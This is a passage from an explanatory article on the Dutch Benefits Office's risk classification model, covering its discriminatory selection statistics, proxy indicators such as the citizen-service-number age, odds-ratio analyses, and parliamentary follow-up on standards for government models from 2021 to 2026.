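| Errors found per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |

An office that counts detected errors will conclude that group A is twice as risky. If it then doubles the checks on group A to 400, it will find 20 errors there and still only 5 in group B, so the gap will seem to have grown. Van Weyenberg made a similar point about self-learning algorithms, saying they could confirm the assumptions people had built into them at the start.

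The last row avoids this mistake by comparing the two groups per check, and on that measure they are equal. The Benefits Office's model was trained on both correct and incorrect applications, so extra checks on one group would not by themselves have misled it.

The error rate among checked applications can mislead if those applications are not typical of their group. Suppose fraud tips lead reviewers to 200 applications from group A that contain 30 of its 50 errors. The error rate among the checked cases is then 15 per cent, against 5 per cent in group B, although the groups as a whole are still identical. This is the more serious concern about the model, because its early training cases included some from the predecessor of the fraud blacklist. According to Van Huffelen's answers in the Tweede Kamer document, the office had never removed a training case from the model, so those early judgements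 remained in it.

Random checks in both groups would solve the measurement problem and could in principle supply the proof De Jong wanted, but they would not meet Van Weyenberg's objection. In the example, someone in group A who makes an error has a one in five chance of being caught, compared with one in ten for someone in group B who makes the same error.

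## What the published model showed and what Omtzigt asked for next, 2021 to 2026

### The release of November 2021

Leijten, rather than Omtzigt, got the government to release its papers on the model. Amnesty International published a report about the model, *Xenofobe machines*, on 26 October 2021. In a debate the next day, Leijten asked the government to make the whole selection system public before the debate ended. Van Huffelen answered that one day was too short. Leijten raised the matter again on 23 November, citing articles by RTL Nieuws and Trouw, and three days later the Ministry of Finance sent parliament more than seventy documents.

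The model itself was not among them. Van Huffelen wrote that it was software, which staff could not simply convert into readable documents. Parliament got the impact assessment with its lists of indicators, and otherwise mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. She could not guarantee that the set was complete, because staff had never filed most of the papers in a central archive. Outsiders could now read about the model but could not enter an application to see how it scored.

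The letter also disclosed that the deputy ombudsman had questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013, the model's first year. After the Benefits Office explained its risk rules, he concluded that they were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The office therefore had an outside warning seven years before the regulator's finding.

### Low income and the thousand highest scores

The articles that Leijten cited were about income. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021), the Tax Administration had confirmed to both news organisations that income was one of about twenty criteria in the model. It said that income and the chance of a wrongful application were statistically linked, that income played only a small part, and that the purpose was to spare poorer households large repayments. (The same article repeated the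 mistaken idea that the model treated dual nationals as a higher risk.)

The aim of protecting people made some sense, since people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and can run up the largest debts. But the ministry conceded in its November letter that the checks themselves had often led to large repayment demands.

The office had already compared the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applicants from one month of 2019 with all the others, in response to questions from an advisory committee on benefits that November. The ministry reprinted the result in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to a letter of April 2022.

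| Characteristic | 1,000 highest scores | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of daycare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Not Dutch | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| At least three children in care | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| Over 10 km from the childcare | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Nearly four in five of the highest scorers were Dutch, and most were single and poor. But people without Dutch nationality were almost five times as common among the highest scorers as among everyone else.

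The office had dropped the citizenship indicator from the childcare version of the model by October 2018, so that indicator could not have directly caused the gap in the 2019 scores. Other indicators must have produced it. This may also explain why citizenship had stopped predicting errors. A regression gives little weight to a characteristic that adds nothing to the others. If income, household type and similar indicators already identified most of the same people, citizenship could become redundant even if foreigners made mistakes as often as before. However, the figures cover a single month, and the ministry did not test this explanation.

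Van Huffelen acknowledged that the office had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield but had not thought enough about its results as a whole. The office did that properly only at the end of 2019, for the advisory committee, after it had stopped using the model. She attributed part of the pattern to demography but could not rule out that bias had played a role.

### Who was selected from 2014 to 2019

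Her successor for benefits, Aukje de Vries, sent parliament a fuller analysis on 21 April 2022. Analysts had searched the office's systems for every work order with the model's "high risk" label and looked up what the office had known about each applicant at the time. They compared these people with everyone receiving the benefit, using one monthly run from the middle of each year. They found no usable data for 2013. For 2014 they could count the cases but could not recover the indicator values from the archive, so the comparisons start in 2015.

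The model had sent about 79,000 people to reviewers, some more than once. Of the 92,000 reviews, about 66,000 concerned housing benefit and 26,000 childcare benefit. The childcare reviews averaged about 370 a month over the 71 months to November 2019, well above the usual 100 to 150 that staff and Koemans had described. Either the lists grew later or the label covered more than the monthly lists.

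| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Housing: selected | Housing: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average income* | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Age of citizen service number, average | 10 years | 18 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| Age of citizen service number, median | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

*The applicant's own income for childcare benefit, household income for housing benefit.

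About 20,000 of the people selected did not have Dutch nationality. Most of them, some 17,000, had applied for housing benefit, which gets far less attention in accounts of the scandal. The childcare group numbered about 4,000. (Some people appear in both counts.)

These percentages imply that non-Dutch applicants were roughly six times as likely to come under review as Dutch applicants, for either benefit. For childcare, non-Dutch applicants made up 21% of those selected and 4% of all recipients, a ratio of 5.25. Dutch applicants made up 79% of those selected and 96% of all recipients, a ratio of 0.82. Dividing 5.25 by 0.82 gives about 6.4.

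This overstates the scores' role by an unknown amount. Only new applications and requested increases could reach a reviewer, but the comparison group included people whose benefit had not changed for years. Recent immigrants are more likely to be applying for the first time, so some of the gap would have appeared even if the office had picked applications at random. A comparison with all new and changed applications would have been fairer.

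The Ministry of Finance also concluded that someone who had differed on one characteristic would probably still have been selected, because those selected stood out on many indicators at once. Averages cannot establish this, because they describe the typical case. For an applicant just above the cut-off, the 9-point difference between Dutch and other applicants in May 2018 could have determined whether they were selected. Rerunning the model on past months without the citizenship indicator would have shown how many such applicants there were.

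### The age of the citizen service number

The analysis identified an indicator that the ministry's earlier letters had not discussed. Both versions of the model used the time since the authorities had activated an applicant's citizen service number, the personal number that Dutch public bodies use. According to the model's impact assessment, which parliament had received in November, the purpose was "to determine how long someone has been in the Netherlands". De Vries's ministry accepted that the indicator could be linked to nationality and informed the Data Protection Authority on 20 April, the day before she wrote to parliament.

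The indicator is an imperfect proxy for nationality because it measures recent arrival much better than citizenship. A Turkish citizen who came to the Netherlands in 1985 has an old number, while a Dutch citizen who was born abroad and arrived last year has a new one. Half of the people selected for childcare benefit had held their number for two years or less, compared with a median of 28 years among all recipients.

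Recent arrivals may well make more mistakes in an unfamiliar system, which could justify offering them help, but a check that delayed payment was a poor way to help them. If the childcare model was still using the indicator in 2019, that may partly explain why foreigners remained so common among the highest scorers after the citizenship indicator was removed. The regulator's finding that the model discriminated concerned only the citizenship indicator.

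### Was it racial profiling?

Amnesty had argued that racial profiling was built into the design of the Tax Administration's model, whereas the regulator had found discrimination by nationality and did not consider racial discrimination proven. The regulator had applied privacy law, under which it mattered what the office intended or could foresee. Amnesty relied on international human rights law, which also covers rules that are discriminatory only in effect, so it did not have to show that officials had ethnicity in mind.

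The documents released after the regulator's report weaken its view that the office could not have foreseen a distinction by ethnicity. The deputy ombudsman had warned of discriminatory effects in 2013, and whoever added the age of the service number wanted to know how long applicants had been in the country. These facts do not prove racial profiling, since neither shows that staff were interested in ethnicity. Neither account included a count of selections by descent.

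### The human rights institute's ratios

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which rules on discrimination complaints, supplied one on 15 September 2022 in its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). According to its summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, dozens of people had asked the Institute to rule on whether the office had discriminated against them because of their non-Dutch descent. Each case raised the question of how an individual parent could prove this.

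The Institute's answer was to look at everyone at once. For each of the office's procedures, according to a description by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, it sorted people into a table by descent and by whether they had experienced the negative outcome. It used a chi-square test to check whether descent and outcome were associated, and an odds ratio to express how strongly. Here is such a table with invented numbers:

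| | Selected | Not selected | Odds of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign descent | 160 | 19,840 | 0.0081 |
| Dutch descent | 80 | 79,920 | 0.0010 |

Dividing the odds gives a ratio of about 8. Because selection is rare here, dividing the probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1 per cent, gives nearly the same result. If selection were common, "eight times the odds" would be very different from "eight times as likely".

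In 2014, the model was eight times as likely to pick people of foreign descent for a further check as people of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*. Across all forms of supervision, the difference was smaller, up to a factor of two on average. Parents of foreign descent were also seven times as likely to get the label "intent or gross negligence", which shut them out of an affordable payment plan. In 2018, they were still five times as likely to get it.

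The factor of eight is compatible with the factor of about six in the ministry's figures. The Institute's figure is for 2014, the year for which the ministry had lost the indicator values. The Institute also compared people by descent, so its group included Dutch citizens with foreign roots. The citizenship indicator treated them like any other Dutch citizens, so it could have raised the ratio only through the people in the group who were not Dutch.

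An odds ratio of this kind measures a difference in treatment, but not its cause. A model with no information on descent might select 1 per cent of single parents on low incomes and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If 40 per cent of parents of foreign descent are single and poor, against 5 per cent of parents of Dutch descent, the model would select 0.46 per cent of parents of foreign descent and 0.145 per cent of parents of Dutch descent. Parents of foreign descent would then be about three times as likely to face a check, purely because of their income and household. To separate this effect from others, researchers would have to compare parents with similar incomes and households.

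The ratio can still matter legally. A neutral-looking criterion that puts one group at a disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless the organisation using it has a good justification. Jacobine Geel, who chaired the Institute, said the results gave sufficient reason to suspect discrimination. Parents who complained therefore did not have to provide further proof, and the Tax Administration had to show, case by case, that it had not discriminated.

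The ratio cannot settle those individual cases either. In the invented table, applying the Dutch rate to parents of foreign descent would have selected 20 of them instead of 160, but the table cannot show which 20.

### Omtzigt's questions about other models

Prompted by journalists' questions, De Vries had also admitted in her letter that the office used the risk scores for more than selecting applications. Besides passing scores to the team that screened fraud signals, the office had used them to help choose addresses for the national intervention teams to inspect. It had also consulted them when deciding whether to investigate a case that the Financial Expertise Centre, a partnership against financial crime, had raised in connection with terrorist financing. Both uses continued until mid-July 2020, months after the model's last run, with scores from late 2019. De Vries called this worrying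 and ordered an external study of who had received the scores and what had happened to the people concerned.

Omtzigt, by then an independent member, raised the subject in written questions of 9 December 2022, which the Tweede Kamer published with the government's answers of 17 March 2023. The ministry had recently released documents on three risk models, two concerning VAT and one predicting which parents would face reclaims they could not repay. Omtzigt asked whether these were the only models in use. The ministry replied that the Tax Administration and the Benefits Office also used several other selection models, and that it had released documents on these three because only they fell within the terms of a freedom of information request.

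He also asked about a detail in one of the released papers, which described the model for problematic reclaims. Like the risk classification model, this model used logistic regression. Its development started from 53 possible indicators, and its data sources included a "target group description". He asked what that meant. It recorded the ground on which a parent without ordinary work qualified for childcare benefit, such as study, a route back to work or a civic integration course. Taking a civic integration course is a fairly direct sign of recent immigration. However, the final model used only eight indicators, mostly about debts, the parents' own contribution and the children in care. Neither the target group nor nationality was among them.

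Omtzigt then asked how the ministry could order a study of the scores' wider use and also conclude that it had no other comparable models. The ministry explained that the study, which it had given to the consultancy PwC in late 2022, covered only the years 2013 to July 2020. To cover the present, staff had reviewed more than 120 "information products" that used some form of analytics and found only the reclaims model comparable.

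This answer is consistent, but it depends on what counts as comparable. In its reply, the ministry described four kinds of analytics in general terms, from simple description to algorithms that determine a decision, but did not say how many products belonged to each. It attached the full list of products, as Omtzigt had requested. This was probably the most useful result of his questions, because others could now check the ministry's classification.

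### Privacy law and the government

In 2022 Omtzigt told Politico that checks and balances had been missing. He raised this again on 15 January 2025, when the House debated the parliamentary inquiry's report. At the time, he led New Social Contract, one of the four governing parties. The Tweede Kamer's transcript is titled *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*.

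He complained that the General Data Protection Regulation was "used against the citizen" and enforced over photographs on a football club's website, but never enforced against the government. Officials had shared the data of people wrongly labelled as fraudsters so widely that the government no longer knew who had them. Yet agencies cited privacy law as a reason not to combine data when they needed to do so to help the same families. He also demanded to know what had happened in the Broedkamer, the Tax Administration's former data analysis unit, where he said staff had broken thirteen laws. Omtzigt, himself an econometrician, said that econometricians should not be let loose at the Tax Administration.

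His position on the regulator's budget fitted awkwardly with this. The inquiry had recommended a gradual increase. Omtzigt pointed out that the budget had already risen from €26 million in 2021 to €49 million, and he would not commit to another €50 million when other needs were also pressing. Six days later his party voted against a motion asking the government for a fuller response to that recommendation. More money would not guarantee enforcement against public bodies, but he did not say how to ensure it.

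### A scientific standard for government models

Omtzigt called for openness about models. The coalition agreement of May 2024 had promised a scientific standard for models and algorithms, which would have to be public and traceable, with a leaflet explaining what each was and was not suitable for. In *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Six Dijkstra* (2025), Omtzigt and his party colleague Jesse Six Dijkstra observed that government action often rested on abstract and sometimes secret models. They asked the government to explain before April how it would draw up the standard, make it enforceable and write the leaflet.

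On 21 January, the chair announced that Omtzigt wanted to postpone the vote on the motion, but Omtzigt said this was an internal misunderstanding. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2025) records that the House adopted the motion with support from parties as far apart as the Socialist Party and the Freedom Party. The Christian Democrats, the SGP (a small Protestant party) and the liberal VVD voted against it, although the VVD had signed the coalition agreement. Omtzigt noted that the government had advised against the motion as untimely.

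The same day, the House adopted a motion by Stephan van Baarle of Denk that related more closely to the history of the risk classification model. In it, the House asked the government to document, for every new risk model, who decided to build it and why, the reason for each indicator, and the safeguards. New Social Contract voted for the motion.

The government replied to Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra on 9 May, after the deadline and after Omtzigt had left parliament. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), state secretary Zsolt Szabó announced that Leiden University would study the available methods for validating, verifying and explaining models, and finish by the end of the year. An expert panel would discuss how governments should choose a model.

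The panel met in June. Universiteit Leiden's *Verslag van uitkomsten van het Data for Policy-panel* (2025) reports that the experts considered transparency necessary but not sufficient, which limits what can be expected of Omtzigt's remedy. Models contain value judgements that publishing the code does not reveal, and citizens often lack the knowledge and support to contest a result even when the information is public.

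The risk classification model partly supports this. A traceable record would have preserved the training data and the 2014 scores, so the inquiry would have had to guess much less. Publication would also have let outsiders object to the citizenship indicator years earlier. But the method was already simple enough for staff to read the points for nationality on a scorecard, and they used it anyway. The motion asked how the government would make models open to scrutiny and did not propose a rule on which characteristics models may use.

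In a letter of 18 December 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the government reported that Leiden had started its research only that autumn. It promised the finished study and the standard before the summer of 2026. In the same letter, it announced an outside analysis of how public bodies use selection tools, to follow up on the regulator's advice on whether the ban on automated decisions covers automated selection. On 12 June 2026 the government published *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), its response to an analysis by the research firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners, probably the one announced in December.
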